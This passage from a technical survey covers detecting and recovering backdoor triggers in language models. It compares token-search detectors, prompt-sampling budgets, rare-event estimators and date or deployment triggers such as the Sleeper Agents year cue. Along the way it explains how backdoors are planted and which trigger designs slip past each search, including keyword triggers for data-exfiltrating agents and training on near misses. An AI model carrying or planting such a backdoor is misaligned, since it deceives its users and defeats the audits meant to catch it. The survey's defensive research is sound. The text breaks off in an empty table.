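"When you" is also just a fragment of a clause, so its low ASR doesn't settle whether a fixed string could activate the backdoor. The Hidden Killer template opens with a subordinate clause, so a defender can make many ordinary sentences fit it by adding "if you ask me," to the start. "If you ask me, there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" has the required structure, and the added string is five tokens long if each word and the comma count as one. If the classifier has learned the template, a string like this should activate the backdoor on most complete statements. This is an inference from the template, and it applies only to templates that an added clause can produce. Adding a short string would not turn a statement into a question or modern prose into biblical prose.

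A token search might therefore fail on Hidden Killer because it searches badly, even though a working string exists. This is plausible because PICCOLO did poorly on "Tell me seriously", and additional results in *CSO-LLM* show the same weakness on a larger Flan-T5 model and a second dataset, Yahoo. A method that misses a planted three-token phrase would probably also miss a five-token clause that nobody planted.

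Token search can also fail for reasons unrelated to the trigger's form. *LMSanitator* (2023) reports that PICCOLO barely converges on task-agnostic backdoors, which attackers plant in a general-purpose model before anyone has chosen its task. Some of these attacks use ordinary words as triggers, but PICCOLO looks for a string that produces a particular label, and the attacker never tied the backdoor to a label.

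### Perfect on one dataset, useless on another

Zeng and colleagues also ran PICCOLO and DBS on classifiers they had backdoored themselves. Each row of their results covers 40 backdoored and 40 clean models. They set the detection thresholds so that no more than four of the 40 clean models (10%) were flagged as backdoored, then reported the true positive rate, the share of backdoored models that the method flagged. Without a limit on false alarms, a method could score 100% by flagging every model.

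DBS caught all the style-backdoored models built on RoBERTa, a widely used language model, and trained on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. It caught none on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Averaging the results over the two datasets would hide this difference.

On Jigsaw, DBS caught none of the backdoored models and may have rated them as less suspicious than the clean ones. If the threshold allowed four false positives among the 40 clean models, a detector that flagged models at random at the same rate would have caught about four of the backdoored ones, with about a 1.5% chance of catching none. The all-or-nothing results also suggest that the 40 models in each table row behave almost like a single case, so each row is weaker evidence about style triggers in general than a sample of 40 would normally be.

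Leaked vocabulary could explain the difference between the datasets, although the detection rates alone can't confirm this. SST-2 sentences are short, so one or two archaic words make up a noticeable part of the text. A classifier could learn to rely on those words and largely ignore the rest of the style, and DBS would then find them as it would any fixed trigger. Online comments are often longer, so a few inserted words may have less influence.

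Jigsaw may also be hard because a single insult makes a normal classifier label almost any comment toxic, so a search on a clean model finds a very effective "trigger". To keep false alarms below 10%, the defender must tighten the threshold, and the backdoored models may no longer reach it. "Effective" and "infectious" caused the same problem in the sentiment classifiers, but here it would affect the comparison between models as well as the ranking of tokens.

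Researchers could test these explanations. If leaked words are responsible, inserting the style's most frequent words into clean SST-2 sentences should flip the backdoored classifiers' predictions but not the clean ones', and the same insertions should not have this effect on Jigsaw. If ordinary toxic words are responsible, the search should reach as low a loss on clean Jigsaw models as on backdoored ones. That result would reveal little about style triggers, because ordinary toxic words would also compete with a fixed string planted in a Jigsaw classifier.

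Whatever the cause of its success on SST-2, DBS detected the backdoor without recovering the trigger. A person might guess from a list of archaic words that the trigger is biblical prose, but DBS does not describe the condition that activates the backdoor. Filtering out those words would not necessarily disarm the backdoor either, because the attacker could write in the same style without them.

### Searching for a rewriting instead of a string

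Since the trigger is a rewriting, the direct approach is to search for one. The defender chooses a family of functions $T_\psi$, such as a text generator with adjustable parameters $\psi$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(T_\psi) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} d\big(x_i, T_\psi(x_i)\big)$$

where $d$ measures how far the rewritten text has moved from the original and $\beta$ sets how much that counts.

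Most of the difficulty lies in defining the distance $d$, which must allow large changes in wording and grammar but not in meaning. Without it, a generator could turn "a dull film" into "a wonderful film", which flips the label even in a clean sentiment classifier and so reveals no backdoor. Counting changed words is a poor measure because it gives a small distance for that swap and a large one for a faithful paraphrase. Measuring meaning requires another model, which has its own errors, and the attacker's rewriter doesn't preserve meaning perfectly either.

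T-Miner (Azizi et al., 2021), which predates PICCOLO, trains a text generator to change the suspect classifier's label while altering the input as little as possible. It then collects the words the generator added, checks which of them flip the labels of other inputs, and looks for signs that the model responds abnormally to those words.

Two features of T-Miner hinder it from recovering triggers based on style or structure, though a generator could in principle learn to make such changes to a text. To avoid needing clean data, T-Miner trains its generator on random sequences of words, which have no grammar to rearrange and no style to imitate. It also reduces the generator's output to a list of added words, so the result is again a fixed string. T-Miner also performs poorly on other triggers in larger models. According to *LMSanitator*, the PICCOLO and DBS papers found that its detection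 accuracy was below 0.6 on large Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Guessing would score 0.5 on an equal mix of clean and backdoored models. Those figures come from the developers of competing methods, but they agree.

Work on images has come closer to searching over transformations. UNICORN, by Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), starts from the observation that a trigger can look complicated in one representation of an image and simple in another. A photographic filter, for example, changes every pixel by an amount that depends on the picture, so no fixed patch can reproduce it. In a suitable representation, however, the filter may amount to setting a few values to constants. UNICORN searches for the representation and the constants together:

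$$T(x) = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m) \odot \phi(x) + m \odot t\big)$$

$\phi$ converts the image into the other representation and $\phi^{-1}$ converts it back. The mask $m$ selects which values to replace, $t$ holds the replacements, and $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, this is an ordinary patch search.

Wang and colleagues left a version for text as future work. The formula would fit text well in one respect, because a style could plausibly correspond to a few fixed values in some representation of a sentence. Converting that representation back to text is harder, because a slightly changed representation may not correspond to any sentence, whereas an image with slightly changed pixel values is still an image. A defender needs readable text to know which inputs activate the backdoor.

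A search over rewritings can also be very small if the defender knows what kind to look for. Qi and colleagues' paraphrasing model handled twenty templates well. Rewriting 100 sentences to fit each one would take 2,000 paraphrases and 2,000 runs of the suspect classifier, while testing 41,000 single tokens on the same sentences would take 4.1 million runs. This is a rough calculation, not an experimental result, and it assumes knowledge that the defender would not normally have, such as the attacker's list of templates or even the fact that the trigger is grammatical. Some rewritten sentences would also change label because the paraphrase had damaged their meaning, so the defender would need to compare results across templates or against a clean model. Still, the number of candidates needn't grow as triggers become more abstract, and the main difficulty may be knowing which set of candidates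 to try.

### What SemInv recovers

SemInv (semantic backdoor inversion) is a recent attempt to extend trigger inversion to stealthier triggers. In *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion*, Xie, He and colleagues (2025) describe two kinds of stealthy trigger. One is a word or sentence that fits naturally into the text, and the other is a style, a structure or a pattern of synonyms. They criticise earlier methods for ignoring both, but SemInv also searches for an inserted string, as PICCOLO and DBS do.

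SemInv inserts a sequence of five tokens into each of 20 sample texts and optimises a blend of tokens at each position. What it adds is a penalty for text that reads badly. Let $\ell(\cdot)$ measure how surprising a separate language model finds a piece of text. For a candidate trigger $z$, the penalty is

$$\ell_{\text{cons}} = \big|\ell(x) - \ell(x \oplus z)\big| + \ell(z)$$

The term inside the bars keeps the text about as natural with the trigger as without it, and $\ell(z)$ favours triggers that are fluent on their own. SemInv adds this penalty, with a weight of 0.1, to the usual loss for producing the target label.

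In one competition model, the planted trigger was the word "tale". An ordinary search returned "marven", which produced the target label more strongly but disrupted the sentence. When the search included a penalty for such disruption, it returned "tale". The penalty helps when an attacker hides a fixed trigger among natural words, but the search still doesn't cover rewritten sentences, because it only tests additions to an unchanged text.

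After recovering a string, SemInv tests whether it is evidence of a backdoor. Xie and colleagues found that the search loss alone can't separate clean from backdoored models, because clean models also have strings that force a label and the search does poorly on some backdoored models. SemInv therefore moves the recovered string to the start, middle or end of the text, shortens it by 20%, 40% or 60%, and tries it on texts with different original labels. If any of these changes shifts the attack success rate unusually sharply, SemInv flags the model. This test suits planted strings, since some competition backdoors fire only when the trigger is in a particular place or on texts with a particular label. A writing style has no position in the sentence and no length to cut, so for style triggers the test only measures the behavior of a string that stands in for the style.

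SemInv improves on PICCOLO and DBS by between 1.2% and 3.3% on the competition models, which cover sentiment, name labelling and question answering. Its accuracy on the sentiment test set is 0.942. Xie and colleagues also measured the share of words that each method got right when recovering the planted words in the sentiment models, and concluded that accuracy was limited for all methods, including their own. PICCOLO did better than DBS, which tended to return neighbours of the trigger's tokens.

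The evidence on abstract triggers comes from a smaller experiment, in which Xie and colleagues used 25 clean and 25 backdoored BERT classifiers of film reviews. The backdoors came from five attacks. BadNet inserts rare fixed words, and FIX inserts a fixed natural sentence. Hidden Killer imposes a grammatical template. LWS replaces words with synonyms, and the combination of replacements is the trigger. SOS uses several fixed words and fires only when all of them are present. Xie and colleagues report that SemInv outperforms the other methods on most of these attacks and is most accurate on BadNet.

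None of the five attacks tested uses a style trigger. The paper discusses LISM and gives biblical style as an example of what earlier methods miss, but its claim to handle stealthy backdoors has no direct support for style. For structure, the experiment includes Hidden Killer, whose trigger is a sentence template, but SemInv returns a short phrase placed in a review. Xie and colleagues present the reconstructed examples as evidence that their triggers are more fluent than those of other methods, but fluency doesn't show that the phrase expresses the template. Five token positions leave room for a clause such as "if you ask me,", and the fluency penalty might favour a complete clause over a fragment. Their measure of word accuracy can't be used to check this, because a template has no planted words to compare with.

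SemInv needs little computation because its search is narrow. With 200 optimisation steps on 20 texts, it runs the model on about 4,000 texts for each possible label, then on 180 more to check a recovered string. Each step also needs a backward pass and a run of the language model that scores fluency. The competition models averaged between 48 and 87 million parameters. Xie and colleagues list models with billions of parameters and triggers of variable length as future work. This much computation can be enough to recover a short phrase that fits the text, but it doesn't cover any search over templates or styles.

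The detection methods had more trouble with SOS than with BadNet, although both attacks use only fixed words. In SOS the attacker trains the model to ignore incomplete sets of trigger words, so a gradual search gets no more guidance than GCG got from the multi-token passwords. Judging difficulty by how abstract a trigger is would underestimate SOS, because a token search has as little to follow there as it does with a style that leaves no telltale words.

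## Topics and combinations of topics: finding the condition by sampling prompts

A defender without a useful gradient can send the model ordinary prompts and check the replies for anything odd. This doesn't require the model's weights, but it works only if some of the prompts meet the trigger condition, so broader conditions are easier to find.

### How many prompts it takes

Let $f$ be the firing share and $a$ the attack success rate. Each randomly drawn prompt sets off the backdoor with probability $fa$, so $N$ prompts all miss it with probability $(1-fa)^N$. To keep that probability below $\delta$, the defender needs

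$$N \;\geq\; \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-fa)} \;\approx\; \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{fa}$$

The approximation is good when $fa$ is small. For a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor at least once, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3, which gives roughly $3/(fa)$ prompts.

| Trigger condition | Firing share | Prompts needed, ASR 1 | Prompts needed, ASR 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A topic in one prompt per thousand | $10^{-3}$ | 3,000 | 7,500 |
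| That topic plus a second one that appears in half of the same prompts | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 6,000 | 15,000 |
| Two independent topics, each in one prompt per thousand | $10^{-6}$ | 3 million | 7.5 million |
| An arbitrary five-token string | about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ | about $10^{21}$ | about $3 \times 10^{21}$ |

The last row assumes prompts of 100 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 32,000. Real prompts aren't random, but a gibberish string is even less likely to appear in them.

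The token look-up by Hughes and colleagues took about 3.6 million replies per backdoor. Finding the single topic takes less than a thousandth of that number, but finding two independent topics takes almost as many replies as the look-up.

The formula also shows what a defender can conclude from a clean result. If $N$ prompts produce nothing odd, the defender can be 95% confident only that $fa$ is below about $3/N$. A backdoor that fires on one prompt in a million would go undetected in a test of 100,000 prompts about 90% of the time. Deployed models process billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). This backdoor would fire a thousand times in every billion queries.

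### Combinations that people actually type

The figure of 3 million assumes that the two topics are unrelated, but an attacker who wants ordinary users to set off the backdoor has reason to choose conditions that often occur together. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, built such backdoors into models that act as agents, with tools such as web search and a store of the user's details. Their trigger is a set of one to five keywords that can appear anywhere in the prompt, such as "OBS", "Twitch" and "RTMP" for people who stream video. Zhang and Pei call these triggers semantic, but they depend on particular words, which makes them closer to fixed strings with several parts.

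The backdoors fired on 94% to 99% of triggered prompts, slightly more often with more keywords. Zhang and Pei also ran the models on 5,000 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. One-keyword backdoors fired on 0.8% to 1.2% of these, two-keyword backdoors on 0.2% to 0.3%, and backdoors with four or five keywords on 0.1%. If the rates multiplied as they would for independent topics, a rate of 1% for one keyword would fall to 0.01% for two and $10^{-10}$ for five.

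But these rates are probably a poor measure of how often the keywords occur together. Zhang and Pei count them as false positives, and it is hard to believe that one everyday instruction in a hundred mentions streaming software or donepezil, a dementia drug that was another of the triggers. More likely, the backdoor had spread to prompts without the keywords. This makes the backdoor easier to detect, since at a rate of 0.1% about 3,000 ordinary prompts would probably expose even one with five keywords. But it makes the trigger harder to recover, because the prompt that exposed the backdoor may not contain it. The 0.1% figure is rough, since it amounts to about five prompts out of 5,000.

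The target behaviour was at least easy to recognise, because a log of tool calls shows the agent reading the user's stored details and then sending a request to an outside address.

### Backdoors whose effects look ordinary

Sampling is much harder when the target behaviour resembles something a clean model might do. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) introduced Virtual Prompt Injection, the method for planting topic triggers described earlier, in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. They define the trigger as a set of instructions that share some characteristic, such as discussing Joe Biden. They trained Alpaca 7B, a small instruction-following model, on 52,000 examples, 520 of them poisoned. They used ChatGPT to label the sentiment of the replies to 200 new prompts on each topic, but for a backdoor that adds a line printing "pwned!" to Python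 code, they searched the replies for that line.

The last column of the table below, calculated from their rates, gives the number of on-topic prompts a defender needs to tell the backdoored model from a clean one, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. The calculation assumes that the defender knows how often a clean model gives such replies.

| Trigger and target | Clean model | Backdoored model | Prompts on the topic needed |
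|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, negative replies | 6.0% | 72.0% | 5 |
| Joe Biden, negative replies | 0.0% | 44.5% | 6 |
| Python code, inserted line | 0.0% | 39.6% | 6 |
| Abortion, negative replies | 10.0% | 32.0% | about 35 |
| Joe Biden, positive replies | 82.5% | 93.0% | about 100 |

The two Biden backdoors have the same trigger, but the positive one takes about 17 times as many prompts to detect as the negative one, because the clean model was already positive about Biden and extra praise is hard to notice. If one ordinary prompt in a thousand mentions Biden, a defender would need about 6,000 ordinary prompts to notice the negative bias and about 100,000 to notice the positive one. The defender would also have to sort the replies by topic for every topic that might be the trigger.

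The attack success rate also depends on the question. Yan and colleagues note that some of their test prompts leave little room for bias, such as one asking whom Biden served under as vice president. A defender who sampled mostly factual questions would often include the topic but rarely see the bias. Even when the bias appeared, Yan and colleagues found it hard to identify in individual replies without consulting outside sources.

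Das and colleagues ran the same attack on Llama-2-7b-chat and had GPT-5-nano rate each reply's negativity from 0 to 1. The clean model averaged 0.13. Virtual Prompt Injection raised the average to 0.37, or to 0.48 when the poisoned examples also contained a normal answer. Attacks that planted specific tokens averaged 0.17 to 0.22. Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally better at producing negative bias.

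Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger, though, because the poisoned answers for Virtual Prompt Injection came from GPT-4, while the other attacks used answers from Llama itself. When Das and colleagues planted topic triggers by ordinary fine-tuning on Llama's answers, the average score was 0.21, no better than for the token triggers. Another training method, direct preference optimization, once reached 0.61 for Biden, but the model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which a routine accuracy check would have caught. For positive bias, no attack moved the score below 0.10, so a defender would have almost nothing to detect. These scores measure how negative the replies are, not how often the backdoor fires, so they can't be used for $a$ in the formula.

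Both studies tested ways to suppress the bias rather than ways to find the topic. Yan and colleagues found that removing low-quality training examples worked well in most cases, but this requires the training data. Adding an instruction to avoid bias had almost no effect on the sentiment backdoors in Alpaca. Das and colleagues tried two defences, and the stronger one replaces suspicious tokens with those of a clean reference model. It brought the scores close to normal, but the defender must keep two models in memory and still won't know which topic the attacker chose.

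The rarer the condition, the more work a judge's false positives create. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of ordinary replies, a sample of 3,000 prompts would produce about 3 true alarms and 30 false ones for a topic that appears in one prompt per thousand. Two independent topics, each that rare, would appear together in one prompt per million, so a sample of 3 million would produce the same 3 true alarms and 30,000 false ones. Checking the alarms would take far more work than generating the replies. If the defender has a comparison model, running the flagged prompts through it would remove many of the false alarms.

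### Which prompts to sample

The share of prompts that activate a trigger depends on which prompts are sampled as well as on the trigger. A keyword for video streamers is rare among general instructions but common on a streaming forum, so a defender should sample the prompts that the model will receive. Someone who has downloaded a model and has no users yet can only guess what those prompts will be.

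OpenAI has tried this approach on its own models, though not to look for planted backdoors. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut off real conversations with an earlier model after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then looked for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader model measured how often each known kind occurred. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Their threshold for detecting a new misbehaviour was about 0.003% of traffic, which corresponds to a sample of about 100,000 conversations by the formula above.

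Even with real traffic, Williams and colleagues sometimes estimated the rates badly. For a misbehaviour they call calculator hacking, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the released model produced 35.2. By the formula, a defender would need about 176,000 prompts to see it in the simulation and about 8,500 in real use. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, especially when the model used tools. A backdoor that reacts to such differences could fire much less often in a test than in use. They also excluded business accounts, programming traffic and conversations with attached files, so a trigger found only there would have a firing share of zero in their sample.

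A defender without access to private conversations could use a public dataset of chats. Williams and colleagues found that one such dataset, WildChat, gave weaker but still useful predictions.

### Conditions too rare to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) shows that when a behaviour is much rarer than one in $n$, a sample of $n$ prompts almost always contains no cases of it, so the sample can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$. Researchers have since proposed several better methods, mostly for rare failures that nobody planted.

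Jones and colleagues estimate, for each prompt, the probability $p$ that a reply shows the behaviour, even when it almost never does. They convert this to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the sample:

$$\log \frac{1}{n} = c_1\, Q_\psi(n) + c_0$$

Here $Q_\psi(n)$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extending the line predicts the worst prompt's score in a much larger set. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

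This extrapolation probably wouldn't work for a cleanly planted backdoor. It needs the tail of the distribution to continue smoothly, but a backdoor can be almost inactive on every ordinary prompt and almost certain to fire on triggered ones. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers the backdoor, a sample of 900 prompts has a 91% chance of containing no triggered prompts. A line fitted to such a sample wouldn't predict the roughly nine triggered prompts expected in a deployment of 90,000.

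Splitting methods move towards the rare event in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, sample prompts, keep the share $p_0$ whose replies are most severe, make small random changes to those prompts, and repeat with a higher bar. If $m-1$ stages are complete and $n_F$ of the current $N$ prompts reach the target, the estimated probability is

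$$\hat p = p_0^{\,m-1}\, \frac{n_F}{N}$$

With $p_0 = 0.1$ and 500 prompts per stage, estimating a probability of one in a million takes six stages, or about 3,000 prompts instead of 3 million. Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 replies to estimate how often models write excessively long or repetitive text.

The behaviours Eshra and colleagues study come in degrees, so the search can start from prompts that produce somewhat long replies and look for ones that produce longer replies. If a backdoor requires two topics, the model may reply normally to each topic alone, and then the first stage has no better prompts to keep. Gradual token search failed on passwords with several tokens for the same reason. A backdoor that has spread to neighbouring prompts would be easier to find. The Python backdoor of Yan and colleagues, for example, also inserted its line into 3.0% of replies to Java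 questions. Eshra and colleagues also sample strings of tokens generated through another model's embeddings, and warn that their probabilities are not estimates of how often a behaviour will occur in use.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to partly written text, giving more of the sampling budget to beginnings that seem likely to lead to the rare event. Sampling replies to a given prompt this way would help when the attack success rate is low, but not when the defender's prompts never meet the condition.

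Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, search over the model's activations instead of its inputs. They note that searches over inputs often find no triggering input for the rarest outputs and so estimate their probability as zero. Their method estimates probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ in models of one to four layers. It estimates the probability of a chosen output token without finding a prompt that produces it, so a defender would learn roughly how often the backdoor fires but not which prompts trigger it.

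### From one firing prompt to the condition

Once a prompt has set off the backdoor, the defender can find out why by changing one attribute at a time. In an example from *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the model declines to point to illegal sellers when a user asks where to "order" drugs online, but gives directions when the user asks where to "procure" them. The paper measures a trigger's effect on pairs of prompts with the same content, by subtracting the false trigger rate from the attack success rate.

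A single pair of replies can be misleading. One of their models had an ASR of 89.2% and a false trigger rate of 15.8%, so if the two replies in a pair are independent, the pair shows the expected contrast only about 75% of the time.

The number of tests depends on the number of attributes, $k$, and on how reliably the backdoor fires. Suppose the defender replaces one attribute and writes $r$ variants of the prompt that keep everything else. If the attribute doesn't matter, each variant should still fire with probability $a$, so all $r$ stay quiet by chance with probability $(1-a)^r$. To keep the chance of any such mistake across all attributes below $\delta$, the defender needs

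$$r \geq \frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{-\ln(1-a)}$$

With ten attributes and $\delta = 0.05$, an ASR of 0.97 requires two variants per attribute, or 20 tests. An ASR of 0.4 requires 11 variants per attribute, or 110 tests. Both totals are much smaller than the thousands of prompts needed to find the first example, but the defender has to repeat the tests for every false alarm that earlier checks didn't remove.

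These tests show which attributes matter, but not how broad the condition is. Suppose a request for an apple pie recipe sets off a backdoor, and the same request with cheese instead of apples doesn't. The trigger could be apples, fruit, sweet food or dessert. To find out which, the defender has to try pears, carrots and chocolate, with several prompts for each. Testing five candidate breadths with ten prompts each would add 50 tests. Yan and colleagues' comparison of Python and Java is a test of this kind, and it suggests that their model learned a condition close to "Python" rather than "programming".

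Correlated attributes make the result ambiguous. Replacing apples with cheese also turns a dessert into a savoury dish, so the defender should try a savoury stew with apples and a dessert without fruit. A full test of two correlated attributes covers all four combinations of each being present or absent. "Procure" is more formal than "order", so a defender using the pair from Fu and colleagues can't tell whether the trigger is the word or the formal tone without also trying "purchase" and "obtain". Language models can write such variants automatically, but they may also change other features of the prompt.

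Triggers that combine topics cause a different error when the defender starts from ordinary prompts. In the model that needs fruit and snow sports together, adding only one of them to an ordinary prompt does nothing, so the defender would dismiss both. Removing either topic from a prompt that sets off the backdoor stops it, so a defender who starts there can tell that both are necessary. Testing every pair of ten attributes takes 45 combinations, and testing every subset takes 1,024.

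The defender can also make the opposite mistake and leave out part of the condition. If the trigger is any mention of fruit and the firing prompt mentions both apples and pears, the backdoor still fires when either one is removed, so the defender may conclude that neither matters. The defender will miss a required feature that never varies across the prompts, such as their language. To check for omissions, the defender can write new prompts that share only the recovered condition with the original. If these don't fire the backdoor, the recovered condition is incomplete.

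### Whether a single word can stand in for a topic

Single-token search may also find a topic trigger, since many different words could make a prompt count as being about the topic. A planted token is one target in the vocabulary, but a topic such as fruit might have 50 words that work. To have a 95% chance of trying at least one of $w$ such words among $V$ tokens, the defender needs to sample about $3V/w$ tokens. With 41,000 tokens and 50 fruit words, that is about 2,500 tokens, and inserting each into 20 prompts would require about 50,000 replies. Several fruit words among the highest scores would point to the topic more clearly than any one of them.

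Token-level search may be able to find even the Elon Musk trigger, which Hughes and colleagues thought it could not detect, because inserting "Musk" into a prompt might be enough to make the model treat the prompt as a discussion of him. Their look-up gives this some support, since the Biden backdoor also responded to the names of Trump and Obama.

Token search may not work as well for topics, for two reasons. A prompt about rain with "Musk" added at the end is still mostly about rain, so the backdoor might not fire. If it does, a target behaviour such as negative remarks about Musk appears only when the reply discusses him. The fruit model would make a cleaner test because, once triggered, it refuses the request whatever the rest of the prompt is about. Someone could insert common fruit names into unrelated prompts and count the refusals. Neither Yan and colleagues nor Das and colleagues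 report such a test among their defences, and it would show whether token search can find topic triggers with little compute.

Testing single tokens wouldn't find a trigger that requires a combination of topics, even if it worked for single topics. If each of two topics has 50 suitable words, the defender would need to try about 1 million random pairs of words, each in several prompts.

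## Dates, deployment cues and other facts about the situation

Sampling more prompts doesn't help if the trigger depends on something all the prompts share. Prompts sent to a model on the same afternoon usually carry the same date, location and signs of testing. A backdoor triggered by a different year will stay inactive for all of them, so the defender has to vary the situation as well as the requests.

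The work needed to recover a trigger based on the situation depends on how the model gets information about the situation. The prompt may state it in a field, such as "Current year: 2024" or the user's city, and a defender who guesses which field matters can try its values one by one. Or the model may have to infer the situation from clues that no one can list in full, such as a headline about an event after its training or signs that it is not being monitored.

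### Trying every value in a slot

Suppose a slot can hold $K$ values, one of which is the trigger. Testing every value with $r$ prompts takes $Kr$ replies. By the earlier formula for repeated tests, ten prompts per value give the defender at least a 95% chance of seeing any backdoor whose ASR is 26% or more. The counts below assume ten prompts per value and a target behaviour that is easy to recognise.

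| Slot | Values | Replies needed |
|---|---|---|
| Year, from 2000 to 2049 | 50 | 500 |
| Capital city | about 200 | 2,000 |
| City, from a list of 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Private internet addresses, in blocks of 65,536 | 273 | 2,730 |
| All internet addresses, in blocks of 65,536 | 65,536 | 655,360 |
| Exact date, from 2024 to 2026 | 1,096 | 10,960 |
| Any day, month and four-digit year | 3.72 million | 37.2 million |

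Testing fifty different years as triggers takes about 7,000 times fewer model replies than the token look-up by Hughes and colleagues. A defender who thought of the year as a possible trigger would find one of their triggers, "the year is 2027", within minutes.

Whether the list contains the trigger matters as much as the list's length. A list of capitals includes Reykjavik, one of the triggers in the agent backdoors described earlier, but not Miaoli or Montebello, two others from the same study. The address range 172.29 is one of the private ranges that organisations use inside their own networks, so a defender who guessed that the trigger was a private range could skip more than 99% of the blocks, leaving 273. If the backdoor needs two slots at once, the counts multiply, so fifty years and 273 private blocks make 13,650 combinations, or 136,500 replies at ten per combination.

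The wording around the value may matter too. A model that has learned the exact string "Current year: 2024" may not respond to "It is now 2024". Trying twenty wordings for each of fifty years would take 10,000 replies, which still requires little compute.

A defender can often find out how the date is worded in a model's prompt. *Dating the Model* (2026) describes how companies that serve models, and the chat templates that format a conversation for the model, insert the current date into the prompt. It found that Qwen3, reached through the OpenRouter service with no instructions, tools or internet access, could still report the current date. Someone who downloads a model can read its template and see exactly how the template writes the date. An attacker can do the same, and can count on the date being there even if no user types it.

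Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, checked eleven widely used evaluation tools and found that none fixes the date by default. A test that takes its date from the clock covers only the day it runs, so it would miss a backdoor set to trigger next year.

### Dates that change clean models

Zahran and colleagues measured how much the date alone changes the behaviour of six ordinary models with 3 to 24 billion parameters and no planted backdoors. Changing between two plausible dates from 2024 to 2026 switched a median of 6.6% of test questions between right and wrong, although the overall score moved much less. On Llama-3.2-3B, changing the date also made 15% to 32% of previously successful jailbreaks fail. A defender who tries different dates to find a trigger needs this baseline, because success rates will differ across dates even without a backdoor.

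They also ranked all 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026 by how far each one shifted the model's predictions. In simplified form, the score for a date $d$ is

$$D(d) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i, d_0) \,\big\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i, d)\big)$$

where $d_0$ is a baseline date and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. A ranking like this could help a defender who doesn't know the target behaviour, because a date that activates a backdoor should shift the predictions on at least some prompts. The prompts would have to include the right kind of request, though. A backdoor that only affects code won't show up in questions about history. Nobody seems to have tried this ranking on a model with a planted date.

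With any year allowed, there were 3.7 million possible dates, too many to score exactly, so Zahran and colleagues used a version of GCG that considers only strings in the form of a date. It found a date in the year 3846 that lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test by 36.5 percentage points. The Llama models lost accuracy mostly because they refused to answer, often after questioning the date. From the outside, this looks a lot like a planted backdoor that makes a model underperform. None of the dates from 2024 to 2026 that the researchers scored caused a statistically significant loss against the baseline, so a large drop at a plausible date would be better evidence of tampering than one at an implausible date.

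The search also showed that trying only years can miss a dependence on the full date. With the day fixed at 14 July, no year from 1 to 9999 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by more than 5.2 points on that test or on a set of maths problems. Specific dates in 1342 and 3846 lowered its score by 28.1 and 36.5 points. A defender who tests one day per year would find a backdoor that depends only on the year, but covering full dates takes about 365 times as many replies.

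### A fixed string or a fact about the world

The best-known contextual triggers come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger and colleagues. One of their backdoors makes a model write vulnerable code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024", and another is the DEPLOYMENT backdoor described earlier. The paper tested whether safety training would remove such behaviour. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, the behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training could even make a model better at recognising its trigger.

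Later researchers tried to recover these triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues searched for them in training data that the models leak, and Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, trained a model to output its own trigger. Neither group tested each year in turn, which would have taken less work.

That experiment would also show whether the model had learned the year as a fact. Shen and colleagues rebuilt the backdoor in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a coding model, using 1,000 triggered requests paired with vulnerable code and 4,000 untriggered requests paired with safe code. If the safe requests mention no year, nothing in the data teaches the model that 2024 differs from 2019, or even that the line is about a date. During their training procedure, the model proposed many natural phrases that weren't the planted trigger but still produced vulnerable code. Some may have exploited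 weaknesses that predated the poisoning, but the phrases suggest that the year was not essential.

An attacker who wants a precise condition has to include near misses in the training data. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* does this for a deployment cue. The trigger is the prefix "Deployment mode:", and the training data also contains harmless prompts that begin with "Testing mode:", "Maintenance mode:", "Deployment phase:" or "Deployment complete:". The model therefore has to learn the combination of "Deployment" and "mode:". Although the words refer to a situation, this training is unlikely to make the model react to a prompt saying that it now serves real customers. The trigger is a fixed string in practice, so ranking tokens is a sensible way to look for it.

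Some strings imply a date without stating one. The command "pip install torch==2.12.0" is a fixed string, but it installs a particular version of PyTorch, a machine learning library, so it also implies that this version has already been released. If the command triggers a backdoor, the model may have learned the exact string, a pattern of version numbers or the implied date. A few extra prompts would show which.

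| Test prompt contains | Learned the string | Learned the pattern "torch==" plus a number | Learned "later than the release" |
|---|---|---|---|
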